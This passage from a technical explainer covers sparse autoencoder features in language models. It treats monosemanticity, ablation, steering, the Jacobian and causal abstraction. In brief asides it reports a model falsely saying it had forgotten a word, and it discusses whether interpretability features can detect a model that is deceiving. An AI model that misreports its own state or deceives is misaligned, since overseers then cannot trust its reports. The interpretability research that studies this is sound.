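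There is good evidence that these four features meet both definitions. However, the researchers describe them as cherry-picked for ease of analysis, and a concept such as fantasy games has no comparable score.

### Why a single layer makes the functional test easy

The model in this study has one attention step, which passes information between tokens, followed by one layer of neurons. The SAE reads those neurons. After them come only fixed matrices and the normalization, so the feature's effect vector in context $c$ is approximately

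$$\mathbf{e}_i(c)\approx-\frac{f_i(c)}{\sigma(c)}\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $f_i(c)$ is the feature's activation and $\sigma(c)$ is the normalization scale in that context. The context can make the effect larger or smaller but can't change its direction. If an activation of 6 raises the logit of an Arabic letter by 3, an activation of 2 raises it by 1 at the same scale. One list of logit weights therefore describes what the feature does in every text. Steering is also safer here than in a deep model, because a high activation only strengthens the usual effect and can't set off a dormant component like reader B in the earlier example.

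The same property makes part of the functional definition trivial, because every direction in this layer has constant effects, even the neuron that promotes both Russian and Korean tokens. The remaining question is whether the promoted tokens belong to one concept, which Bricken and colleagues could answer by reading the list. Deeper networks can have features whose use depends on the context, but this model can't, so the study couldn't have found one.

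"Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that the linear structure of its one-layer model may make its results less likely to carry over to larger models. The linear structure also supports one of the paper's working assumptions, that strong activations matter most and weak, less specific ones can be discounted. This follows from the equation above in a one-layer model, but in larger models it rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments, according to the paper.

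### How typical features scored

In the paper's "Global Analysis" section, Bricken and colleagues scored a broader sample to find out whether the chosen features were exceptional. They first excluded 168 features that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million, which left 3,636 of the original 4,096.

Adam Jermyn, a coauthor, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one examines only the texts that activate them most, so Jermyn rated examples from the whole range of activation strengths, 412 intervals in all. The median neuron scored 0 because Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The rating combined activations and logit weights into one number, so it doesn't show how well the effects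 on the output alone matched the hypothesis.

Anthropic's language model Claude evaluated a larger sample of features and neurons. It wrote an explanation of each one from examples of its activations, then used the explanation to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

They then gave Claude the same explanation and asked whether the feature would promote particular tokens. Half of these tokens were among those with the highest logit weights, and half were random. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons.

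This test is the paper's best evidence about the functional side of typical features, because it compares their effects with an explanation based only on their activations. Features beat chance by 24 percentage points, three times the margin for neurons. But about a quarter of the answers for features were wrong, and it isn't clear whether Claude's explanations were poor or the features' effects didn't match their activations. The test also covers only the most strongly promoted tokens, so a feature could raise the logits of a second, unrelated group by a smaller amount without lowering its score.

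The features did better on the criterion about the layer as a whole. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and 94.5% with their largest dictionary. Together, the features therefore preserve most of what the rest of the model uses from the layer, but this result does not show what function any single feature serves. Bricken and colleagues doubted that their features were completely monosemantic, since some polysemanticity might be hidden in weak activations.

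### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activation vectors from halfway through the network. Half of the layers come after that point, so a fixed list of logit weights can no longer summarise what a feature does.

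For each feature it examines closely, "Scaling Monosemanticity" aims to show high specificity and what it calls influence on behaviour, meaning that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. It tests specificity on four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated roughly 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well, but weak ones matched less well. The bridge feature, for example, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

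To test whether features influence behaviour, the researchers fixed them at multiples of their highest observed activation. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. They call such results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. They had based those interpretations only on texts where the features were naturally active, so the results could have contradicted the interpretations.

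Their most thorough case is a feature for errors in code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and also on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Templeton and colleagues point out that this shows only a response to bugs, and they tested the effects separately:

- At three times the maximum on correct code, the model invented an error message.
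- At minus five times the maximum on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.
- With the same negative setting and a prompt for another line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly, although this result depended on details of the prompt.

All three results make sense if later layers use the feature as a signal of whether the code contains an error. That fits the single-variable reading, in which one variable can have several effects. The experiments on faulty code are closer to normal use than most steering, because the feature was already active on that code. However, setting the feature to minus five times its maximum is a much larger change than ablation, and an ordinary SAE feature can never have a negative activation.

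It is less clear what would have counted as a failure in another experiment, where the researchers asked the model to forget a word. The model replied that it had, which is impossible for this kind of network. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active, and raising it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and state that it couldn't forget it. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. Honesty is a plausible result of raising "internal conflict", but so is a refusal or an anxious apology. "Relevant" behaviour is a lenient standard unless someone writes down the expected effect beforehand and checks what else changed.

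Templeton and colleagues tested the activations of randomly chosen features but not their effects. They had Claude 3 Opus explain each of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict its activations. They also applied the 0-to-3 scale to random features and neurons. Features did significantly better than neurons in both comparisons.

| | Bricken and colleagues, one-layer model | Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet |
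|---|---|---|
| Specificity of chosen features | Four features, compared with a computed score | Four features, rated by a language model |
| Sensitivity of chosen features | Correlation with the same score | A basic check on the Golden Gate Bridge feature in several languages |
| Effects of chosen features | Logit weights, ablation and steering | Steering, with ablation on a few prompts |
| Activations of typical features | Human ratings and Claude's predictions | Claude's predictions and ratings |
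| Effects of typical features | Claude's predictions of logit weights, and part of the human rating | None |

The later study thus has less evidence about the effects of typical features, even though effects are harder to predict in a deep network. Its ablation experiments suggest that this matters, because in one example, which the researchers call somewhat cherry-picked, activation strength was a poor guide to which features the model relied on. The prompt was about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, so the model should answer "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten whose removal most affected this answer. The California feature was among the five most influential but ranked only 97th by activation. Removing it had little effect on a question about the rival of Bryant's team.

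They also say that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, which would be a flaw in their method. They report seeing no evidence of this, but that is only weak reassurance because they looked for effects mostly in features they had selected. They acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

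### The word in 2026

The ambiguity remains in two surveys from 2026. Cirillo and colleagues define polysemanticity as a single neuron responding to multiple concepts, which is the representational sense. They classify SAEs as methods for finding candidate causes, and put the interventions that test those candidates in a separate category. But they also write that a polysemantic neuron confounds the causal pathways of all the concepts it encodes. This assumes that a neuron that responds to several concepts also has several effects.

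Barez and colleagues make causal influence part of the definition. They call a neuron polysemantic if, for two distinct concepts, it is strongly active on inputs for each and intervening on those activations influences the behaviour associated with both. Similarly, they would say that a neuron stands for "blue" only if it is active on the word and can push the output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

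Their definition is stricter than either sense alone. A neuron that is active on French and Catalan but has no effect on Catalan text is polysemantic by its activations but not under this definition. A neuron that is active for only one concept can't be polysemantic under it, even if ablating the neuron changes the output in several unrelated ways. The definition excludes responses to a second concept that don't affect the output, but it also excludes the kind of functional polysemanticity that causes the most trouble for SAEs.

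Barez and colleagues apply the causal standard inconsistently. They define a feature as something causally relevant to its concept, which rules out non-causal features, but elsewhere they write that SAEs produce thousands of "monosemantic features", many of which may be non-causal or illusory.

Researchers who want to compare many SAEs need a score that takes little compute, and the available scores use activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity, and describes three earlier scores. The MonoSemanticity score uses a separate image model to compare the images that activate a feature. The other two need labelled concepts. One measures how well a feature's activations separate the concepts, and the other measures how much adding or removing features changes a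 concept classifier's performance.

The paper's own score, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs neither labels nor a separate model. It describes each image $n$ by the set $B_n$ of SAE features that are active on it, where a feature counts as active if it exceeds its own average on the training data. The score of feature $k$ is the average overlap between pairs of images that activate it:

$$s_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|B_m\cap B_n|}{|B_m\cup B_n|}\right]$$

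If one image activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of five features, for an overlap of 0.6. The reasoning is that a feature for birds' wings will usually be active together with those for beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic feature will be active alongside a more varied set of features. But the score would also be low for a perfectly specific feature if its concept occurs in varied settings, such as the colour red on cars, fruit and flags.

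Like the three older scores, this one doesn't depend on the later layers of the network being studied, but the paper also tests what it calls functional relevance. For each SAE, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise 100 classes of image from the SAE's features, then deleted the features that mattered most for one class and measured the loss of accuracy. Across the 18 SAEs trained on the image model DINOv3, the correlation between the average score and the loss of accuracy from deleting one feature was 0.84. For another model, CLIP, the correlation was 0.78 with one feature deleted but a statistically insignificant 0.16 with 32 deleted.

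In these results, a higher average score goes with a class's information being concentrated in few features. The results don't show how the original network uses those features, because the researchers added a classifier to read them.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Judging features by their activations means assuming that each one has a meaning people can understand in isolation. Critics call the full version of this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network computes entirely with directions in its activation space, and that each direction stands for a concept people can understand. If both claims were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely.

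The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a program uses a counter to repeat a step ten times. The counter has a single, precise role, but it need not correspond to any property of the program's input or output. The situations in which the counter equals 4 might look unrelated, even though anyone who read the code would understand the counter immediately. A network could contain similar variables, which would be functionally monosemantic but might rank among the worst features in the dictionary on a score based on activations.

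A feature's meaning may also depend on the computation it takes part in. In small language models, for instance, some SAE features help track whether a noun is singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. The texts that activate these features most strongly suggest more specific meanings, so a label based on those texts would omit this role.

Enlarging the dictionary doesn't necessarily help. If a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, a large SAE could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each would be highly specific, but the dictionary would no longer show that the network handles colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one feature for every example in its training data, which would make its features perfectly specific without explaining anything about the network.

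The most radical objection is that a network may not represent all its knowledge as features. A chess program that searches thousands of positions can select a move as a result of the whole search, without any component that represents the reasons for that move. Barez and colleagues mention a related argument that features may emerge from circuit dynamics instead of existing as explicitly represented objects. On this view, researchers should first work out what a circuit does and then ask what its parts mean.

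One reply from defenders of the hypothesis is that we should expect directions wherever a network has to combine several pieces of information and then make decisions based on each. Combining them is easier if each has its own part of the activation space, and a simple yes-or-no decision defines a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. This efficiency argument makes some directions likely but doesn't show that networks use only directions.

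Another reply is that a failure to interpret some features wouldn't refute the claim about directions, since the network might compute with directions that mean nothing to people. Current methods may be unable to distinguish this case from one where the claim is false, so the hypothesis is hard to test until researchers can define a feature without relying on human interpretation. However, Barez and colleagues cite some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, from several studies in which representations were nonlinear or spread over several interacting dimensions.

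The objections undermine the inference from "people can describe what activates most of these features" to "these features are the parts the network computes with". The tests on typical features support the first statement much better than the second. Even critics accept, however, that many interesting concepts have directions and that SAEs are a good way to find them.

### What different uses presuppose

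How much this gap matters depends on the purpose. The least demanding purpose is detecting a topic, such as flagging conversations about biological weapons. A feature with high specificity and sensitivity would do this well even if the network never used it. Sensitivity matters because a detector has to catch most cases, but Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring it rigorously.

Detecting what a model is *doing* requires functional evidence. Templeton and colleagues warn that there is a difference between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A feature for deception might be active because the model is deceiving someone or because it is processing a spy novel. The same problem arose when they asked the model about itself and found active features for ghosts, emotions and dangerous AI. They write that it is unclear how the model uses these features. For instance,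 it might need the concept of emotion to deny having emotions.

Anyone who steers a model with a feature assumes that the feature's effects are limited to its concept at the strength used, and the feature's activations can't establish that. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They might have predicted the abuse from the texts that activate the feature, but not the self-criticism. Anyone who wants to steer a model needs to measure such side effects directly, ideally at several strengths and on many prompts.

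Ablating a feature to remove a concept also requires that the concept not reach later layers by another route. Even in the one-layer model, several features besides the main one responded to Arabic and related scripts, so deleting the main one would leave part of the information in place. Cirillo and colleagues add that a dictionary may not contain the relevant concept, which is a problem for suppressing bias or making a model unlearn something.

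The most demanding use is an audit that examines every feature to show that a model lacks some dangerous property. Such an audit needs accurate labels, effects that match those labels, and a complete dictionary. Dictionaries are still far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They also point out that a missing feature doesn't mean missing information, since a model could specify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Similarly, a dangerous plan could be a combination of individually harmless features, which an auditor checking one feature at a time would miss.

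## How one direction comes to have several effects

Ablating a feature always removes the same direction from the activation vector, scaled by the feature's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* points out that this determines only the immediate change. The effect on the output depends on the later layers, which can process the change differently in different texts.

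### From the decoder direction to the logits

Let $F_c$ be the function that the remaining layers compute in context $c$, from an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to the logits. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, write the effect of ablating feature $j$ as a difference and then approximate it for small changes:

$$\mathbf{e}_j(c)=F_c(\mathbf{x}-f_j\mathbf{d}_j)-F_c(\mathbf{x})\approx -f_j\,J(c)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

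The Jacobian $J(c)$ is a table of how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of $\mathbf{x}$. Suppose a feature for surprise has the decoder direction $\mathbf{d} = (1, 0)$, and the only logits are those of "joy" and "fear". If increasing the first coordinate by one unit raises "joy" by 2 in one context, then $J\mathbf{d}$ is (2, 0). If the same increase raises "fear" by 2 in another context, then $J\mathbf{d}$ is (0, 2), which is orthogonal to the first effect even though the direction $\mathbf{d}$ is the same.

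One direction can't have several effects if $F_c$ is the same affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) in every context, because its Jacobian $J(c)$ is then constant. The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied is close to this case, so one list of logit weights per feature was enough there. In a deeper model, $J(c)$ depends on the rest of the text.

Even a constant Jacobian can change the angles between directions. If a network adds two coordinates, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical effects. Decoder directions are therefore an unreliable guide to effects. In an experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, removing a direction found by a probe changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, but ablating the 16 SAE features that best matched this direction changed it on only 6.8%. Ablating a different set of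 16 features, selected because they matched the direction and the output was sensitive to them, changed it on 12.1%.

It is less clear how much the Jacobian varies in practice. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared Jacobians of single layers at 50 activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B, Google's open 26-layer model. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only around 0.5 in middle layers, even for prompts about the same concept. The score compares only the strongest output directions of one layer, whereas a feature in the middle of the network acts through a dozen or so layers, across which small differences can accumulate. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests more variation. It finds a linear map that almost exactly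 reproduces a model's output for a given text, but predicts that the map will be very different a short distance away.

### Several components read the same direction

Language models process text in a residual stream, which holds one activation vector per token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them (*MicroLens*, 2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to shared memory because layers add to it instead of overwriting it. A direction that one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

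Suppose a feature for plural nouns is active on "dogs". One component that reads this feature might promote "are" over "is", and another might promote "their" over "its". If each unit of activation raises the logit for "are" by 2 through the first component and the logit for "their" by 1.5 through the second, ablating the feature at an activation of 1 lowers both logits by the same amounts. Both effects are consequences of the noun being plural.

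Having several readers doesn't by itself make a feature's effect vary with context. If both readers were linear and always received the feature in the same way, ablation would lower "are" by 2 and "their" by 1.5 in every text, so the effect would be constant even though the feature had more than one use. The effect changes from one text to another only if something switches readers on and off or alters what they receive.

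### Other features switch an effect on or off

A nonlinear reader can respond to a feature only in certain contexts, as reader B in the French example responds to the French feature only in legal text. The same mechanism could give "surprise" its two effects. Suppose one reader computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+b-1)$ and promotes "joy", where $s$ is 1 if the text is about a surprise and $b$ is 1 if it is about a birthday. A second reader does the same with diagnoses and promotes "fear". Ablating the surprise feature then lowers "joy" by 1 on a text about a surprise birthday party and lowers "fear" by 1 on a text about a surprise diagnosis. If the text mentions neither a birthday nor a diagnosis, ablation has no effect through these readers.

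Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that networks represent combinations of concepts alongside the individual concepts. Claflin trained a second model to predict an SAE's reconstruction error from its features and from products of pairs of features, and extracted 7,500 "integration features" from this second model. Raising or lowering one of them changed the logits of formal and emotional words in a way that wasn't just the sum of an effect on formality and an effect on emotion (p = 0.027). However, this feature had responded the most strongly to the test texts, and integration features aren't ordinary SAE features. The products of pairs also accounted for only 4.5% of the correction to the SAE's error, so the experiment shows that such interactions can occur but not that they are common.

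In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) give an exact geometric description of this switching in ReLU networks. Each neuron divides activation space into a side where it is on and a side where it is off, and together the neurons cut the space into regions called polytopes. Within one polytope the network is affine, so the Jacobian is constant and every direction has a fixed effect. When the activation vector crosses a boundary, a neuron switches and the Jacobian changes.

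The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one neuron and usually have similar Jacobians. Black and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, that matched a single kind of text across many regions. This is some evidence that directions can keep their meaning, but the researchers tested which texts matched each direction, not its effects.

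A direction's context coherence measures how much its effect changes. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define it as the length of the average effect divided by the average length of the effects:

$$\rho_c(\mathbf{v})=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_c[G_c\mathbf{v}]\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Here $G_c$ is the Jacobian from one token's activation vector to the final layer, averaged over the following tokens. If a direction's effect is (1, 0) in half of contexts and (0, 1) in the other half, the average effect is (0.5, 0.5) and the coherence is 0.71. If the effects are instead (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel and the coherence is 0. A prompt containing "today is opposite day" could reverse an effect in this way.

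Ostrow and colleagues built a toy task around such reversals. The network had to predict a sequence in which each token showed either a hidden state or its opposite, and the token before it revealed which. When reversals were as common as non-reversals, the ideal predictor had a context coherence of 0, because the same evidence pushed its prediction each way equally often. Small trained transformers had much higher coherence. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may favour processing that doesn't depend on context. If that also holds in large models, features would have more consistent effects across contexts than the task requires, but the evidence so far comes from two-layer networks.

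### Attention carries a feature to different places

Attention moves information between tokens. In each attention head, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The query, key and value matrices all read the residual stream, as *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) notes. A single feature can therefore influence both which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them.

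In "The dogs wagged", the plural feature is active on "dogs" but has to affect the prediction after "wagged". If an attention head at "wagged" gives "dogs" a weight of 0.9, it carries most of the feature's contribution to that position. In a longer sentence with several other nouns, the weight might be 0.1, and the same activation would have a ninth of the effect through that head.

Attention weights depend on pairs of features. An attention score is a sum of products between features at the attending token and features at a token it can attend to. A feature that marks "dogs" as a plural noun raises the score only if the later token has a matching feature, so attention also determines whether a feature has a particular effect.

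A feature can also be active at a token where the network doesn't use it. *MicroLens* examined questions that require an intermediate fact, like the earlier one about Kobe Bryant, where the model first has to think of California. The intermediate fact was readable at two tokens, but editing it at each token showed that the model used it at only one. Someone who ablated the direction at the other token would wrongly conclude that the model didn't need it.

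Some features seem to stand for an operation instead of a piece of information. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* calls them pointer-like, by analogy with a program variable that stores the location of a value. For example, a copying feature might promote whichever word followed the same phrase earlier in the text. It would promote "lamp" in one text and "river" in another, so its effect vectors would have little in common even though it always performed the same operation.

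### Normalization changes what every reader receives

Before a transformer's attention heads and neurons read the residual stream, a normalization step rescales it to a standard size. In simplified form, this step divides the vector by its length. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), where the feature contributes the 3 and another concept contributes the 4. Its length is 5, so the heads and neurons receive (0.6, 0.8).

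Ablating the feature leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) after normalization. The other concept's signal rises from 0.8 to 1, although the ablation left its component at 4. Steering the feature to 12 instead gives (12, 4), which normalizes to about (0.95, 0.32), so the other concept's signal falls to less than half its original strength. Strong steering can thus suppress concepts whose directions are perpendicular to the feature's. In the one-layer formula, normalization changed only the size of an effect, because that formula treated the scale as fixed.

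### Overlap with readers for other concepts

In superposition, a decoder direction usually overlaps slightly with readers for other concepts. Suppose a reader for an unrelated concept has a threshold of 0.5 and overlaps the feature's direction by 0.1. When the feature has a natural activation of 2, the reader receives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is below the threshold, so it does not fire. If someone steers the feature to 10, the reader receives 1.0 and fires.

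Overlaps of this size are common. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, each has an overlap above 0.1 in absolute value with roughly a hundred others. Thresholds suppress most of the resulting interference. In an example from Black and colleagues, one neuron stands for a cat ear, a car wheel and a clock face, and another for a dog nose, a dumbbell and a car wheel. Together they can activate a car neuron without activating neurons for any of the other meanings.

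The threshold offers less protection when the reader's own concept is present. If that concept contributes 1 to the reader's input, the reader is already on, and any further input changes its output:

| Output of the reader | Feature at 0 (ablated) | Feature at 2 (natural) | Feature at 10 (steered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own concept is absent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Its own concept is present | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

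Ablation therefore has no effect on this reader in most texts, but lowers its output by 0.2 wherever the reader's own concept is present. Weak overlaps can also add up, so three unrelated features that each contribute 0.2 would together activate the reader without steering.

Even an SAE that recovered every concept perfectly would have features with accidental effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) discusses work by Olah and colleagues on interference weights, which are connections between features that exist only because the features share space. Superposition forces the weights between features to overlap, as well as the features themselves, so finding the right features does not separate the connections a network needs from the accidental ones.

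However, not all overlap is accidental. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which may share a few dimensions so that the network can represent their order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when concepts tend to occur together, the overlap between their directions can help the network reconstruct them. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) likewise argues that we should expect related meanings to have overlapping directions. If steering towards "Monday" also makes "Tuesday" more probable, that may reflect how the network represents days, whereas a rise in the probability of an unrelated word is more likely to be interference.

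### Why ablation and strong steering can disagree

In the overlap example, ablation on text without the reader's own concept correctly shows no effect on the reader, while steering to 10 creates a side effect that the network may never produce in normal use. The Jacobian at the natural activation can't predict this side effect because the reader's rate of change is zero below the threshold, and multiplying that by a larger activation still gives zero.

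Side effects of steering are common. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested a range of steering methods and found that stronger interventions generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. On both models tested, none of the methods offered a better trade-off than instructing the model in the prompt. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict, before steering, which other behaviours will change and in which direction. Neither paper shows how many side effects come from accidental overlap and how many from a concept's ordinary uses. An experimenter could separate the two by ablating or slightly raising the feature on natural text and checking whether the same side effect appears in weaker form.

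Black and colleagues found more evidence that scale matters. When they enlarged a whole activation vector inside an image classifier without changing its direction, the classifier's answer for a picture of a cougar changed to a cheetah. They had expected such changes to occur where the vector crossed many region boundaries, but they were only partly right, because the answer also changed often at large sizes, where boundaries were sparse. Boundaries were densest when they shrank the vector to about half its length.

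The dense boundaries at smaller sizes are also a reason for caution about ablation. Setting a strongly active feature to zero can be a large change, for which the Jacobian approximation may fail. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), Sarkar and Deka compared Jacobian-based estimates of features' influence with the results of interventions. The rank correlation was 0.84 when they replaced activations with values from another run, but only 0.36 when they set activations to zero. Running the ablation in full is therefore safer than relying on the approximation.

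### How many directions change the output

If only a few directions affected the output, most features in a large dictionary would have to share their effects or have none. Sarkar and Deka tested this with SAEs of increasing size on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as causally active if its estimated influence on the output exceeded a threshold, set so that 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary (328) passed. A dictionary 64 times as large had 15.6 times as many regularly active features (about 250,000), but only 4.35 times as many causally active ones (1,427).

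So most of the extra features respond to something in the text but have little individual influence. The size of the gap depends on the threshold, however. With a threshold ten times lower, the number of causally active features grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to noise, but report that their result failed the robustness test they had specified in advance.

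They also estimated the layer's causal dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions that affect the output. It is the effective rank of $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$, which is high if many directions have similar influence and low if a few dominate. Their estimate was 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions. The 95% interval, from 545 to 5,130, is so wide that its upper end exceeds the number of dimensions available. A different measure, of how concentrated influence is among features, gave about 280.

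In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) studied the same layer using the Jacobian averaged over many texts. They found that relatively few directions carry most of the layer's influence on the final layer. They called the strongest 1,536 directions "live" and the other 768 "quiet", but warned that quiet directions may still matter in particular contexts.

These results can both be right, because the two calculations average different things. Suppose a direction raises a logit by 1 in half of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is 0, so it looks quiet in the average Jacobian, but its average squared effect is 1, so it counts fully towards $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$. The average Jacobian therefore can't distinguish a direction that does nothing from one whose effects cancel across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues point out that the average Jacobian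 need not resemble the Jacobian of any actual context.

### Splitting and absorption

So far, each feature has represented one fixed concept, but an SAE can also divide a concept's effects among several features in ways that their activations don't reveal. Feature splitting is the simpler case. Suvorikova and colleagues model it as one feature in a small dictionary corresponding to several in a larger one, each with the same decoder direction but active on a different share of the inputs. A feature for cities might split into one for capitals and one for other cities. Ablating the capitals feature has the full effect on texts about capitals and none on texts about other cities. Each of the two features has a clean activation pattern but accounts for only part of the effect that "city" has in the network.

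Splitting can also make a concept look unimportant. Each half has a smaller average effect across texts about cities than the original feature, and both may fall below a threshold that the original would pass. Sarkar and Deka suspect that this is why the number of causally active features in their results fell from 328 to 171 as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features. They could test this only indirectly, because they hadn't saved the decoder directions.

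In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general feature on some of the inputs where the general feature should be active. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the direction for "city" and $\mathbf{p}$ the direction for "Paris", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is $\mathbf{c}$ on London and $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{p}$ on Paris. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two active features on Paris, with a total activation of 2. The SAE could instead give the Paris feature the direction $(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{p})/\sqrt{2}$ and turn the city feature off on Paris. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total activation is only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption.

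The city feature's encoder can exclude Paris with the weights $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p}$, which give 1 on London and 0 on Paris. But Zhang and colleagues show that if the activation vectors for Paris lay in the middle of those for other cities, no combination of ReLU features that are all active together could cover the other cities and exclude Paris.

After absorption, both features look monosemantic by their activations, because the city feature is active only on cities and the Paris feature only on Paris. If a fifth of city mentions are of Paris, the city feature's sensitivity is 0.8, and a researcher who checked only specificity would miss the gap. Ablating the city feature on a text about Paris has no effect, because the network gets the information that Paris is a city from the Paris feature. Ablating the Paris feature removes that information along with everything specific to Paris.

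To remove "city" everywhere, an experimenter would have to ablate the city feature and also subtract only the $\mathbf{c}$ part of the Paris feature, but that part isn't a separate entry in the dictionary.

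## Testing for a single role with causal abstraction

Ablation can show that a network uses a feature, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that it doesn't show how. To test whether a feature behaves as a single variable, a researcher has to predict what the network will output when the feature is set to a particular new value, and then check. Causal abstraction is the theory that defines such predictions and specifies when a network satisfies them.

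### Matching a network to a simpler model

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for each one that computes its value from the others. A neural network and an algorithm that people can follow are both causal models, but the network has far more variables. Geiger and colleagues ask when the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network.

In their example, the input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the answer is False, because only the first pair matches. A simple algorithm for the task is

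$$Y_1=[X_1=X_2],\qquad Y_2=[X_3=X_4],\qquad Z=[Y_1=Y_2]$$

An alignment links the algorithm to the network by assigning each variable its own group of neurons and mapping that group's activations to a value of the variable. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for this task, four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for $Y_1$ and four others for $Y_2$.

Let $i$ be an intervention that fixes the activations of some of these groups, and let $\omega(i)$ be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate a complete state of the network into values for all the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such intervention,

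$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)=\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state that the network reaches under the intervention and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state that the algorithm reaches. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

If researchers could choose inputs but not intervene inside the network, this equation would require only that the network answer correctly and that its neurons correctly encode $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Neurons can encode these values without influencing anything. Because researchers do intervene inside the network, the equation also tests the neurons' function.

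The translation may give many different activations the same value, which matters when deciding how finely to divide concepts. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked at a crimson target because it was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. By the same reasoning, question marks and exclamation marks can share one value if nothing later in the network depends on the difference.

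*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) distinguishes merging values because they affect later variables in the same way from merging them because earlier variables affect them in the same way. Its example of the second kind groups voters by how political advertisements sway them. The first kind fits the functional sense of monosemanticity, while the second is closer to the representational sense. An abstraction can therefore be correct without grouping values by what the network does with them.

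### One interchange intervention, step by step

Most conceivable interventions set activations to values that no input would produce. An interchange intervention instead takes its values from the network's run on another input. For the shapes task, it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The output is False.
2. Run it on a source input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle. The output is again False, this time because only the second pair matches. Record the activations of the four neurons for $Y_1$.
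3. Run the network on the base input again, but give those four neurons the recorded activations. The later layers compute as usual.
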